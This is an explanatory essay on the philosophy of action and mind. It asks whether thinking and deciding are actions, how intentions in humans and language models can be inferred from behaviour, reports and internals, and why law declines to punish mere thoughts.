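# Are thoughts actions, and can a mind's reasoning be read from outside? The case of humans and machines

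## What do "action", "thought" and "reading a mind" mean?

The philosophy of action concerns the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. Part of the philosophy of mind concerns how anyone can find out what someone else believes, wants or intends. Both fields developed around the study of humans. Researchers now also ask how to find out what language models, computer systems that write text in response to text, believe, want or intend, because people who rely on these systems want to predict what they will do.

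An everyday example connects the two subjects. Ruth runs a project that is six weeks late. On Tuesday evening it occurs to her that she could tell Thursday's meeting that the project is on schedule. She considers the idea and silently decides to do it. On Wednesday she hardly thinks about it. On Thursday she either lies as planned or finds, when her turn comes, that she can't, and tells the truth.

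The idea that crossed Ruth's mind was a passing thought, and many people have such thoughts without acting on them. Resolving to lie was a decision, which happened at a particular moment. From then on she had a standing intention, which lasted through a night's sleep and a day of other work. The lie, if she told it, was an outward deed, the only one of the four that anyone at the meeting could witness. The decision and the deed can each occur without the other, since Ruth could decide to lie and then not do it, or she could have lied on the spur of the moment without having decided anything on Tuesday.

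### Actions and their descriptions

Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats as the usual starting point for the subject. The standard answer comes from Donald Davidson's essay "Agency", in *Essays on Actions and Events* (1980), which holds that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did can be described in a way that makes it true that he did it intentionally. In Davidson's example, I tip out my cup on purpose, thinking that the coffee in it is tea. I did not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still my action, because the same event was also my emptying the cup, which I meant to do. If someone jogs my hand and the coffee spills, no description of the event makes it intentional, so I have not acted.

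Elizabeth Anscombe had already argued in *Intention* (1957) that whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described. She held that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and that the question does not apply if the person answers "I did not know I was doing that". She imagined a man who works a pump handle and so fills a house's water tank with poisoned water. He is moving his arm, pumping, replenishing the supply and poisoning the inhabitants, and whether he does each of these intentionally depends partly on what he knows. Similarly, suppose that when Ruth lies to her colleagues by saying "we are on schedule", she also reassures an investor who has joined the call without her knowledge. She did reassure the investor, but not intentionally.

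Davidson does not mention the body in his criterion. His list of things that people can only do intentionally includes lying, cheating, and taking a square root, which people often do silently. In *Mental Action*, Peacocke uses "mental action" for things a person does intentionally with the mind, such as adding 67 and 78 or deciding to go to the park. She contrasts these with mental events that tend to occur without the person doing anything, like a tickle in the throat or a tune that keeps replaying. By this distinction, Ruth's decision looks like a mental action and the thought that preceded it does not, although philosophers dispute how much thinking counts as mental action.

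Most philosophers who accept Davidson's criterion add that a deed is intentional because the agent's desires and beliefs caused it. Davidson himself showed why this is not enough. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the outcome he wanted, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Davidson concluded that the desire and belief must cause the action "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out what that way is. This matters to anyone who hopes to infer intentions from inner causes. Suppose Ruth's wish to hide the delay makes her so nervous that she misreads a date on her slide and says something false. An investigator could correctly trace the false statement to her wish and still be wrong to call it a lie.

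### Intention

"Intention" covers Ruth's plan for Thursday, the purpose with which she speaks (to protect her budget, say) and the fact that she speaks intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task for a theory of intention is to explain what unites these uses. Davidson at first hoped to explain intention using only desires, beliefs and the actions they cause. He came to think that this left out what he called pure intending. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it, so there is an intention but no action for a desire and a belief to explain. Davidson distinguished forming an intention, which is an event, from having one, which is a state. He was willing to call forming an intention an action, but remarked that doing so told us very little.

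Michael Bratman gave the most influential account of intention. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) points out that people are planners who settle matters in advance to coordinate with others and with themselves at later times. An intention is typically part of such a plan. It commits the person to act when the time comes, whereas a desire is only one influence among others. Once the intention is formed, the person tends not to reconsider it and starts reasoning about how to carry it out. Having resolved to lie, for example, Ruth spends ten minutes on Wednesday taking the timeline out of her slides. Bratman uses consistency to tell intentions from desires. He can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that there is time for only one, but he cannot rationally intend to do both. Similarly, Ruth may want to be honest on Thursday and want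 to hide the delay, but once she intends to hide it, she cannot rationally also intend to disclose it.

None of this guarantees that Ruth will act, and she need not even be confident that she will. Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, while doubting that it is working. Philosophers who hold that intending to do something involves believing one will succeed have to explain why such cases aren't counterexamples. If Davidson is right, a person can sincerely say "I intend to" without predicting that they will succeed.

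Inferring an intention from a deed is also less safe than it looks. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit, so he can hit either but not both. He hits the first through skill, and surely does so intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the second, and he had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed. Since it was not irrational to try for both, Bratman concludes that the player intended something less, and that a person can do a thing intentionally without having intended exactly that thing. Hugh McCann objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that this multiplies intention-like states. One alternative is to say that the player did intend to hit both, and that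 the demand for consistent intentions can sometimes be overridden.

Followers of Anscombe have developed a more radical view, that intending is the early part of doing rather than a separate mental state. On this view, a person who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already on the way to visiting it, however little progress she has made, and Ruth would be engaged in her lie throughout Wednesday. The view has trouble with plans that need no preparation. If someone plans to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, it is hard to say what she is already doing. The following chapters use "intention" in Bratman's sense, to mean a commitment that guides planning and resists reconsideration.

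### Belief, desire and other attitudes

Philosophers call intending a propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. Ruth believes that the project is late, hopes that nobody will ask, and intends that the people at the meeting should think it is on time. The attitude and the proposition both matter, as Chalmers (2025) illustrates in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. An investigator who found the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in an AI system would not know whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the investigator knew the whole proposition, it would matter greatly whether the system held it as a goal, a belief or a supposition made for the sake of argument.

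Anscombe's example of a shopping list shows how a belief differs from an intention with the same content. A shopper fills a basket from a list, and a detective who follows him writes down what he takes. The two lists may match word for word, but when list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list and the shopper corrects the basket (Thompson, 1998, *Intention*). A belief, like the detective's list, is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire or intention, as the basket is supposed to fit the shopper's list. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) argues that it cannot serve as an account of what belief and desire are. Even if that is right, it is a handy way to sort attitudes.

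Attitudes also differ in whether they are active. While Ruth is asleep, her belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, meaning that she has it but is not using it. When she thinks on Thursday morning "now I have to say it", her intention is occurrent, meaning active at that time. This distinction does not quite match the one between unconscious and conscious attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* allows that an attitude can guide someone's behaviour without her noticing, and adds that other people are sometimes better placed to recognise it, especially when it would embarrass her.

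### Four sources of evidence

A colleague who wanted to know on Wednesday what Ruth intended could start from her behaviour. This works better than sceptics expect, since a plain description of what people are doing is, as Anscombe observed, very often a description of what they intend. It works badly for an intention on which the person has not yet acted. The missing timeline in Ruth's slides is a clue, but it also fits a wish for shorter slides. (Whether a belief or a desire is anything beyond a pattern of behaviour is a dispute of its own.)

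He could ask her. People ordinarily treat a speaker as the authority on her own intentions, and her answer could reveal plans that have left no outward trace. But Ruth has a motive to deceive him, and even a sincere answer would not settle everything. Anscombe's man at the pump says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, and Anscombe asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by what he says they are.

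Or he could look inside, by recording a person's brain or examining an AI system's computation. Chalmers divides the study of AI systems into behavioural interpretability, which works from inputs and outputs, and mechanistic interpretability, which works from internal mechanisms.

Written reasoning is easy to confuse with self-report. If Ruth tells a friend on Friday how she came to lie, she is describing reasoning that has ended. If she had listed her reasons under "tell them" and "don't" on Tuesday, while deciding, the list would have been part of the reasoning, as carried digits are part of a long multiplication done on paper. Such a list can be better evidence than a later account, but it can also omit the consideration that moved her, and she may have written it with a reader in mind.

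### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of numbers long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the list at every position using the lists at earlier positions, so the numbers for the word "bank" are different after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. The layers also use a much larger set of numbers, the weights, which are set during training and normally stay the same while the model is in use. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

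Chalmers applies the philosophers' distinction to this machinery, so that a network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. This doesn't perfectly fit something like Ruth's Wednesday. After the model finishes with a token, only the weights, the text so far and any activations the program has kept from processing that text carry over, so an aim that lasts through a long task has to be recoverable from these.

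Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or while they answer. The model produces this text token by token, as it does an answer, so in one respect it is behaviour. But every later token depends on it, so it can also be part of the working-out, as Ruth's two columns were. Producing even one token takes a pass through all the model's layers, and what happens in that pass need not appear in the text.

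Since the whole process is arithmetic on a computer, anyone who has the weights can save every activation, rerun the same text with the same random choices, and change any number along the way. In one common intervention, steering, a researcher replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a chosen list of numbers and α sets its strength, and compares the new output with the original. A customer who can only type messages to the model can do none of this. Nobody can do it to Ruth either, because scanners outside the skull pool the signals of very many neurons, electrodes inside it reach only small patches, and electrical stimulation disturbs whole groups of neighbouring cells. It is also impossible to return her to Tuesday evening and rerun it with one thing changed.

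Complete access to a model's internals still leaves us far from understanding them. A model with 80 layers and a list of 8,000 numbers for each layer produces 640,000 numbers per token, or 320 million for a page of 500 tokens, and none of them is labeled with what it represents.

### Why the two questions belong together

Suppose somebody correctly reads Ruth's mind on Tuesday night. If deciding is something she does, the reader has observed her conduct, and an accurate reading is all he needs to say what she did that evening, even if Thursday's meeting never takes place. If a decision is only a state that tends to lead to conduct, he has evidence about what she will do on Thursday, and he also needs to know how often people in that state follow through. On either view, the thought that first crossed her mind was not conduct, and reading it accurately would give him only weak evidence of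 what she will do later. The same distinctions apply to someone who reads a model's activations and finds it settling on a false answer before it has written a word.

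## Is thinking something we do or something that happens to us?

Ruth spent about ten minutes on Tuesday evening thinking about Thursday's meeting, and decided to lie. Most people would say she did something in those ten minutes, but philosophers disagree about how much of the thinking she did. The best-known argument that she did very little is in Galen Strawson's *Mental ballistics* (2003). Strawson accepts that mental actions exist, but he limits them to preparing the mind for thoughts that then arrive by themselves.

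### Strawson's argument

Strawson begins with how thinking ordinarily feels. He wants some coffee, wonders where the filter papers are, and remembers an errand. He didn't choose these thoughts, and his opponents can agree, since they don't claim that stray thoughts are actions. He then turns to thinking that people do on purpose, where he and his opponents disagree.

Suppose a man announces that he is about to think something, and that his thinking it will be a premeditated action. He then thinks that swifts spend their lives in flight. He intended to produce some thought, but he didn't choose this one. To choose it, he would have needed to have it in mind already. In that case it had come to him earlier, and he hadn't chosen it then either.

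Imagining looks more like an action, because a person can specify the image in advance, such as a pink elephant covered in spangles. Strawson agrees that if the image fits the specification, the person has produced it intentionally. But once she has specified it, he thinks, she can only wait for the image to come. He calls this "mental ballistics" and compares it to darts, where throwing the dart is an action but its entering the board is not.

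Strawson treats reasoning in the same way. Ruth can fix her mind on the question of what to say on Thursday, but the considerations for and against lying occur to her without her choosing them, and her conclusion follows from them as a sort of rational reflex. Her own work is concentrating, bringing her mind back when it wanders, repeating key words to herself and clearing her head, which Strawson calls catalytic. Levy points out in *What Is ‘Mental Action’?* that Strawson makes an exception for some decisions, allowing that a person acts when she simply picks between options she has equally good reason to choose.

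Strawson argues that nobody can choose a particular thought before having it, and that once someone has started thinking, the process runs without steering. The second point is much weaker than the first.

### Does the argument abolish bodily action too?

When Ruth reaches for a glass of water, she doesn't choose the path of her hand, its acceleration, the force of her grip or the order in which her muscles contract. Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, argues that if unchosen details make imagining something that merely happens to us, they do the same to reaching. Strawson can't keep the preparatory acts as actions either, because he describes them as silently picturing key words, rehearsing inferences and refreshing images of a scene, which are the same kinds of thing he has just classified as arriving automatically. Wu concludes that Strawson's reasoning would leave us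 with no actions at all, so it must contain a mistake.

Seli (2017), in *Strawson’s Case for Mental Passivity*, makes a similar point about raising an arm, and adds that setting one's mind to a topic also has a history that the person didn't control. For example, a woman who sets herself to work out the fastest way to the post office does so because she wants to mail a package and save time, and she didn't produce those desires by an act of will.

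Strawson might accept much of this. Upton and Brent (2018), in *Meditation and the scope of mental action*, note his suggestion that the boundary between acting and mere happening may lie inside the brain, so that even the swing of a footballer's leg is ballistic once he has initiated the kick. This is consistent, but if kicking a ball and working out a sum both fall outside action for the same reason, Strawson has told us how strictly he uses the word "action" and nothing specific to thinking.

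The usual alternative is to allow for non-basic actions, which a person does by doing something else. Strawson compares having a thought to falling after jumping off a wall. Upton and Brent reply, in the spirit of Anscombe, that if someone jumps in order to reach the ground, then reaching the ground is part of what she does, even though gravity causes most of the descent.

The point about content is harder to dismiss because it marks a real difference between thinking and moving. A man can intend to raise his left arm before he raises it, but if he fully specifies a thought in advance, he has already had it. In *Mental Actions*, a review of an essay collection, Boyle (2010) says that thinking lacks the usual gap between setting an aim and carrying it out.

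Seli replies that Strawson demands too much foresight. Someone dividing 1216 by 8 knows what kind of thought she is after, the answer to the division, but doesn't know that it is 152. If she did, she would have no reason to calculate. Many bodily actions are like this too. A woman searching the house for her keys doesn't know that she will find them in the fridge, but searching for them and finding them are still things she does.

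### What the thinker contributes

Alfred Mele, an American philosopher of action, stays closest to Strawson. He distinguishes trying to do something from trying to bring it about that one does it. When he wants to remember what he had for dinner on a certain day, he asks himself what else he did that day, hoping that the memory will follow. He thinks bringing about the remembering is an action, but the remembering itself never is. This gives the thinker more to do than Strawson suggests, because choosing good prompts takes some skill. Wu suspects that he and Mele may not really disagree. A person can't intend to remember that a man's name is John without having already remembered it, but can certainly intend to remember the man's name.

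Wu's own account starts from what he calls the Many-Many Problem, the task of getting from many possible inputs to one of many possible responses. A mathematics student in an exam, for example, has thousands of propositions in memory. Having recalled an axiom, she could use it in a proof, wonder how to typeset it for a journal, or turn it into a jingle. Wu argues that the student acts when her intention to solve the exam question causes the selection of an input and a response. On his account, what she does is controlled as an action of a given type if she carries out the selection because she intends an action of that type. Otherwise, it is automatic in that respect. She is passive only if what happens is automatic in every respect.

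On this account, a single event can be both controlled and automatic. A pianist controls her playing of the intermezzo, while her practised left hand finds its notes automatically. Suppose Ruth tried to think of an excuse in case somebody asked about the missing timeline, and the summer holidays occurred to her. She controlled her thinking of an excuse, but she thought of the holidays in particular automatically. Her first idea of lying did not come from any intention of hers, so she was passive when she had it. Wu accepts that Ruth's intention to find an excuse may itself have arisen automatically, but says this bears on whether her action was free or rational, not on whether she acted.

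Antonia Peacocke puts more weight on guidance. A player in a word game who needs an adjective may think of nouns first and keep going until she gets "squishy". Her readiness to correct course shows that she is in control, although she didn't choose "squishy" beforehand. Peacocke also argues that people perform some mental actions by means of others, and that this affects what they are thinking. If I try to think of a name for my dog and come up with "Freddie", then in thinking of that name I am also thinking that it is a possible name for my dog. That further thought comes from my intention in calling up the word, not from the word alone. So someone who could detect every word passing through my mind might still not know what I was thinking.

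Christopher Peacocke makes the boldest claims for mental action. He counts judging, deciding, calculating and reasoning as actions in exactly the same sense as bodily ones, because each involves an attempt. If someone asks you who led Czechoslovakia when the Soviet Union invaded, and you search your memory and conclude that it was Dubček, he would count both the remembering and the judging as things you did. Judging is the doubtful case, since you can't judge that it was somebody else just because you would like it to have been or because someone offers you ten pounds. Peacocke says that people normally make judgements for reasons, which is true, but many philosophers take the way those reasons constrain a judgement as a sign that the thinker has little control over it. Wu assumes that nobody can intend to judge that a particular thing is so, and therefore treats deliberating as an action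 and the judgement as its automatic last step.

Strawson's image of triggering a process and waiting for the result also doesn't fit some kinds of thinking well. Seli doubts that people wait for anything when they talk to themselves silently. Brian O'Shaughnessy, whose essay Boyle discusses, argues that in such cases the willing doesn't produce the inner speech, because the two are the same event.

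Attention is also hard to fit into Strawson's description of mental action as triggering the arrival of content. Upton and Brent list thirteen things that meditators do, including holding their attention on the breath, noticing that it has strayed, and emptying the mind of thoughts. They concede that several of these, such as shifting attention to something new, do trigger the arrival of content. Holding attention steady probably does not, unless it consists of many tiny acts of refocusing, which experienced meditators don't report. Removing a thought without replacing it fits the description even less well. Strawson does count attending and blanking the mind as actions, so these examples are a problem more for his description of mental action than for his list of actions. Much of the evidence is also introspective, though Upton and Brent cite experiments, including one by MacLean and colleagues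 from 2010, in which meditation training helped people sustain their attention for longer.

### Covert and overt acts

Some earlier philosophers accepted mental action only as secondary to outward action. In 1959, Stuart Hampshire called it "shadowy and parasitic" and compared silently agreeing with a claim to holding back a spoken assertion. Gilbert Ryle accepted that some thinking is something we do, but held that a full description would present it as practice or preparation for something outward. These views fit Ruth rehearsing her lie in the bath, but not a man who multiplies large numbers in his head to get to sleep.

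Levy doubts that there is a deep line between mental and bodily acts. He argues that movement doesn't separate them, since things move in the brain during silent thought, and that the use of muscles doesn't either, since directing one's gaze at a rooftop seems to be a mental act and uses eye muscles. He then compares a sum done in the head with the same sum done on paper. The digits come to mind in the same way in both, so if that disqualifies the silent sum as an action, it also disqualifies the written one, which everyone regards as something a person does. To the objection that the writer controls her hand, Levy replies that stopping her hand controls whether she goes on calculating, and that she can stop a silent calculation too. Strawson could insist that the writer only makes pencil marks while the numbers come to her, but that would imply that nobody has ever done a sum on paper.

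Levy tentatively suggests that it might be more useful to divide acts into covert and overt. An act is overt, roughly, if a well-placed onlooker could see what the person is doing. Some cases complicate this definition. Donald saws and hammers in his garden and seems to be building a boat, but he is building a fake one to annoy a neighbour who longs for a boat of her own. Sarah is making bread while she lies on the sofa waiting for the dough to rise. And if a brain scanner could show that someone was making a decision, the decision would become less covert but otherwise stay the same. This last consequence makes the proposal more attractive to someone interested in reading minds. Calling an act covert describes how hard it is to observe and leaves open whether the person did anything.

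### Can anyone intend at will?

Deciding differs from imagining, because a person who can imagine an elephant for money cannot always form an intention for money. The philosopher Gregory Kavka showed this in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin, and if you pass the test, the money will be in your account by morning, before the time for drinking.

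You can't win the million by planning to collect the money and then pour the toxin away, because then you don't intend to drink it. You have to be committed to drinking, but you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Since you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink, you can't seriously plan on it. Kavka rules out ways around the problem, such as hypnosis or a side bet that would give you a reason to drink. He concludes that intentions depend on reasons for doing the thing intended, and that a reward for the intention alone is the wrong kind of reason.

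David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that a rational person can assess the whole course of action, and that intending to drink and then drinking leaves you far better off than never forming the intention. Bratman replied that by the afternoon you can no longer affect whether you get the money, but you can still choose whether to drink, so a sensible planner would reconsider. Even if Gauthier is right, he has shown that you can intend to drink only by finding a reason to drink, not that you can intend it at will.

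This doesn't make deciding passive. If the billionaire had offered the money for making up your mind by midnight about whether to accept a job, you could earn it. You control whether and when you settle the question, and how you settle it depends largely on the merits of the job. David Owens and Thomas Pink, two contributors to the volume that Boyle reviews, take a similar view. Both accept that people can't form decisions at will, but Owens holds that our capacity to choose is free in the same sense as our actions, and Pink holds that a decision is an action with a goal and is rational only if it is likely enough to lead to what one has decided on.

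In the same volume, Pamela Hieronymi distinguishes managerial from evaluative control over one's attitudes. Ruth would exercise managerial control if she asked a friend to hold her to the truth on Thursday, since she would be working on her own mind as she might work on any other object. She exercises evaluative control when she thinks again about whether to lie, because her intention embodies her answer to that question. Kavka's billionaire forbids managerial tricks, and evaluative control can't produce the intention to drink the toxin because the offer gives no reason to drink it.

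Having an intention is a state, as Davidson held, so it wasn't something else Ruth was doing after she decided. Antonia Peacocke says that belief can't be an action either, because it is also a state. Ruth can still act by reopening the question.

### Decisions as the end of a race

A newer argument for passivity comes from neuroscience. Carruthers, in *Mental actions*, a post about his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, describes an experiment in which people watch moving dots and press one key if the overall motion is to the right and another if it is to the left. On the standard model, the brain keeps a running total of the evidence for each answer. Each total changes with incoming evidence plus random noise, and the first to reach a fixed threshold determines the key press. A higher threshold makes people slower but more accurate.

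Carruthers identifies the decision with the crossing of the threshold. Unlike any bodily action, the crossing takes no appreciable time and nobody controls it. He concludes that decisions, which philosophers had regarded as clear cases of mental action, are "paradigmatically passive".

A reader who commented on the post asked whether judgements about dots share one mechanism with decisions in general, and whether an earlier, conditional decision (to press one key if the dots go right and the other if they go left) might be an act. The model doesn't cover that decision, which is more like Ruth's. It is also unclear why a momentary event can't be something a person does. A runner wins a race at the instant she crosses the line, and winning is something she did, by running. Wu treats decisions similarly, as the automatic culmination of deliberating. Participants who want to be accurate can also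 wait for more evidence, which gives them some influence over when the decision occurs.

Carruthers raises a problem for Mele, who thinks that deciding is a momentary act of forming an intention and that people do it without doing anything else. If a decision is the crossing of a threshold, it is hard to see what would make that crossing an act when it is considered separately from the deliberation that led to it.

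### How well do people control their thoughts?

In the most famous experiment on thought suppression, reported in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students to say their thoughts aloud into a tape recorder. They told some of the students to spend five minutes not thinking of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they failed. These students thought of the bear more than once a minute on average. When they were then asked to think about the bear for five minutes, they did so more than students who had started with that task. In a second experiment, students who had a red Volkswagen ready as a replacement thought showed less of this rebound. A 2001 meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street combined 28 controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound.

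The task itself causes part of the difficulty, since nobody can ring a bell for thoughts of a bear without watching for them. Wegner later built a theory on this, in which suppressing a thought combines a deliberate search for other things to think about with an automatic check for the unwanted thought, and the check keeps that thought accessible. This is good evidence for Strawson's view that people cannot directly veto what comes to mind. But thinking about the Volkswagen helped the students, which shows that they could influence their thoughts by doing something else. This is the kind of control that Mele describes.

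Minds also wander often. Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010), in *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, used a phone app to question 2,250 adults at random moments and found them thinking about something other than what they were doing 46.9 per cent of the time. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued from empirical research that about two-thirds of conscious mental life isn't active. The phone survey alone can't support such a claim, because it counts planning a holiday while washing up as mind-wandering, though the planning may be deliberate.

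Carruthers goes further and compares a wandering mind to a tourist strolling around an unfamiliar city. The stroll has no overall goal, but each turn is an action. Similarly, he argues, each change of topic results from an unconscious decision to redirect attention towards something that matters more to the person, and it feels passive only because she is unaware of what prompted it. The comparison is of limited help because the tourist turns up a street intentionally, to read a shop sign, whereas a change of topic may not be intentional. If it isn't, then it isn't an action by Davidson's criterion or by Wu's, even if the mechanism behind it is purposeful.

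Carruthers has a stronger case for distrusting feelings of passivity. Seli describes an experiment by Wegner and Thalia Wheatley in which a volunteer and a confederate jointly moved a cursor over a screen of about 50 objects. On some trials the confederate forced the cursor to stop on an object whose name the volunteer heard through headphones. Volunteers rated these forced stops as more intended when they heard the name shortly before the stop than when they heard it thirty seconds before. If people can feel that they intended something they didn't do, they may also do something without feeling that they are doing it. Seli suspects that Strawson feels he is waiting for his thoughts partly because of his theory.

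### Which mental events are actions?

| View | What the person does | What merely happens |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | Setting the mind to a topic, bringing it back, picking between equally good options | Images, ideas, judgements, most decisions |
| Mele | Deciding, bringing it about that one remembers | The remembering itself |
| Christopher Peacocke | Judging, deciding, calculating, reasoning, remembering | Whatever involves no attempt |
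| Antonia Peacocke | Any thinking that the person guides to fit an intention | Tunes that replay, thoughts that intrude |
| Wu | Recalling, imagining and deliberating, so far as intended | Unintended details, and the final judgement or decision taken by itself |
| Carruthers | Inner speech, remembering, imagining, each turn of a wandering mind | Decisions |

On all of these views except perhaps Carruthers's, the idea of lying simply occurred to Ruth. Even Strawson would agree that she acted when she turned her mind to Thursday and kept it there. There is a strong case that her deliberating was also an action, because the only arguments against this would equally imply that reaching for a glass is not an action. Her decision is the hardest to classify. Wu's account best fits both the toxin puzzle and the dots experiment. On that account, Ruth controlled whether she settled the question, and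 her answer depended on how the reasons struck her. The decision was therefore hers in roughly the way that a conclusion belongs to the person who worked it out.

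## Are people answerable for what they only think?

Many people would think worse of Ruth for deciding to lie, even if she lost her nerve on Thursday and told the truth. Criminal law is more lenient towards people who decide to do something forbidden but don't do it. A crime normally consists of a guilty act (*actus reus*) committed with a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Someone who walks off with another person's coat by mistake is not a thief, and neither is someone who decides to steal one but stays at home. Some minor offences, such as speeding, don't require a guilty mind, but a guilty mind alone is not enough. Even England's Treason Act of 1351, which made it a crime to "compass or imagine" the king's death, required proof of an open deed.

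### From a wish to a crime

The English case *R v Jones* (1990) shows how far a person can go before he is guilty of an attempt. Jones's lover had left him for a man called Foreman. Jones bought several guns, shortened the barrel of one and test-fired it. One morning, wearing a crash helmet with the visor down, he went to the school where Foreman dropped off his daughter. He got into Foreman's car, took the loaded gun out of a bag and pointed it at Foreman, who grabbed it and escaped.

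Jones presumably began by wishing Foreman dead, then formed the intention to kill him. Neither was a crime, even if he had written the plan in a diary. Under section 1 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt only if they intend the crime and do something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. The Court of Appeal treated buying, shortening and loading the gun, and going to the school, as preparation. Once Jones was in the car and pointing the gun, a jury could convict him of attempted murder, although his lawyers argued that he still had to release the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it.

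Prosecutors follow the same approach. *Inchoate offences*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, says it is important to ask whether the defendant actually tried to commit the crime or only got ready to. This can favour people who came very close. In a case described by the study site PastPaperHero, police caught a man with a threatening note outside a post office he meant to rob, but the court held that he had only been preparing. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law in many American states, draws the line earlier, so lying in wait for a victim can count as an attempt. Under that rule, Jones might have been guilty before he reached the car.

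Parliament can also make preparation itself a crime, as it did for terrorism in 2006. Conspiracy can apply even earlier, because people commit it when they agree to carry out a crime, whether or not anyone does so (Oxford University Press, *Chapter 11 Summary*, 2019). If a friend had agreed to help Jones kill Foreman, both would have been guilty of conspiracy before anyone bought a gun. But two people who privately intend the same murder have not conspired, because they have not agreed to commit it.

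These offences depend largely on the guilty mind. In English law, according to Oxford University Press, a person can be guilty of attempt or conspiracy even if the crime was impossible, so Jones would still have been guilty if someone had secretly filled his gun with blanks. The legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow (2020), in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, argues that punishment should always target the criminal action and never the accompanying mental state as a separate wrong. He thinks following this principle would change how the law punishes attempts, hate crimes and terrorism.

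Since so much depends on intention, courts have to distinguish it from fantasy. The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, did this in *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015). Valle, a New York police officer, had chatted online with 24 people about kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew. Investigators classed his exchanges with 21 of them as fantasy, and prosecutors charged him with conspiring with the other three. A jury convicted him, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeals court agreed, with one dissent.

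The supposedly real chats mentioned the same kinds of prices, dates and human-sized ovens as the others. In them, Valle agreed to abduct one woman in Manhattan and another in Ohio, and to lure his wife to India or Pakistan, all on the same day. He had searched online for how to make chloroform. He also had lunch with one of the women, but he took his wife and baby along and never gave his supposed accomplice the woman's address. The court held that his interest in sexual violence was relevant to whether he intended to commit it, but did not prove that intent. Although investigators had thousands of private messages detailing what Valle liked to imagine, they could tell very little from them about what he had committed himself to doing.

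### Why does the law protect thoughts?

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22 (48) (art. 18)* (1993) interprets it as allowing no limits on what people think or believe, even in a public emergency, and adds that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. Governments may restrict only how people manifest a religion or belief, such as through worship or teaching, and only where necessary to protect things like public safety or other people's rights.

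Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights makes the same distinction. The Convention lets states suspend Article 9 in an emergency, but still requires them to keep to their other international obligations, which for its members include Article 18. It remains unclear what counts as interfering with a thought. In a 2021 report for the UN, the special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief encouraged human rights bodies to clarify the scope of freedom of thought.

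One traditional reason for not punishing thoughts is that they are hard to prove. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, considered a fixed plan to break the law almost as heinous as carrying it out, but said that no earthly court can search the heart. Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), replies that courts already establish intentions on which nobody has acted. For example, it is a US federal crime to hijack a car with intent to kill or seriously harm the driver, including when the hijacker would do so only if the driver resisted. Prosecutors can prove this intent from what the hijacker told an accomplice, even if he took no step towards hurting anyone. Valle's case shows how hard such proof can be, but this difficulty is a reason to acquit people when the evidence is weak. This reason for not punishing thoughts would also weaken if brain recordings, the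 subject of a later chapter, became reliable evidence of intention.

Others appeal to liberty. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen warned that if the law punished every improper thought, "all mankind would be criminals". H. L. A. Hart added that finding the guilty would require vast intrusions into private life. Mendlow answers Stephen that life would also be intolerable if the law punished every unkind act, yet nobody concludes that the law should leave all acts unpunished. A government could punish only firm intentions to kill. This reply is weaker against Hart, because police looking for the few murderous intentions would have to search many innocent minds. But Hart's point is an objection to searching for thoughts, and doesn't show that punishing a man who freely confesses his intention would wrong him.

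Antony Duff argues that the law should leave someone who intends a crime room to change his mind. In his view, the state treats such a person as a responsible agent by trying to persuade him instead of punishing him in advance. Mendlow objects that this assumes the intention isn't already a punishable wrong. He thinks it can be, since a deliberate intention to kill may be as dangerous as reckless driving if the person is able to carry it out. He also doubts that it is respectful to keep expecting someone to change his mind when all the evidence suggests he won't.

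Mendlow's own explanation is that punishing thought is an indirect form of mind control. He argues that the state may punish only what it could, in principle, forcibly stop simply because it is wrong. Police may take stolen goods from a thief, but they may not remove an intention from someone's head just because it is wicked, even with a device that did no other damage. So he concludes that the state may not punish the intention either. His main evidence is that this principle fits American law, and he admits that he hasn't fully justified it. A critic could reply that a threat of punishment gives people a reason to change their minds, whereas the device would bypass their reasoning.

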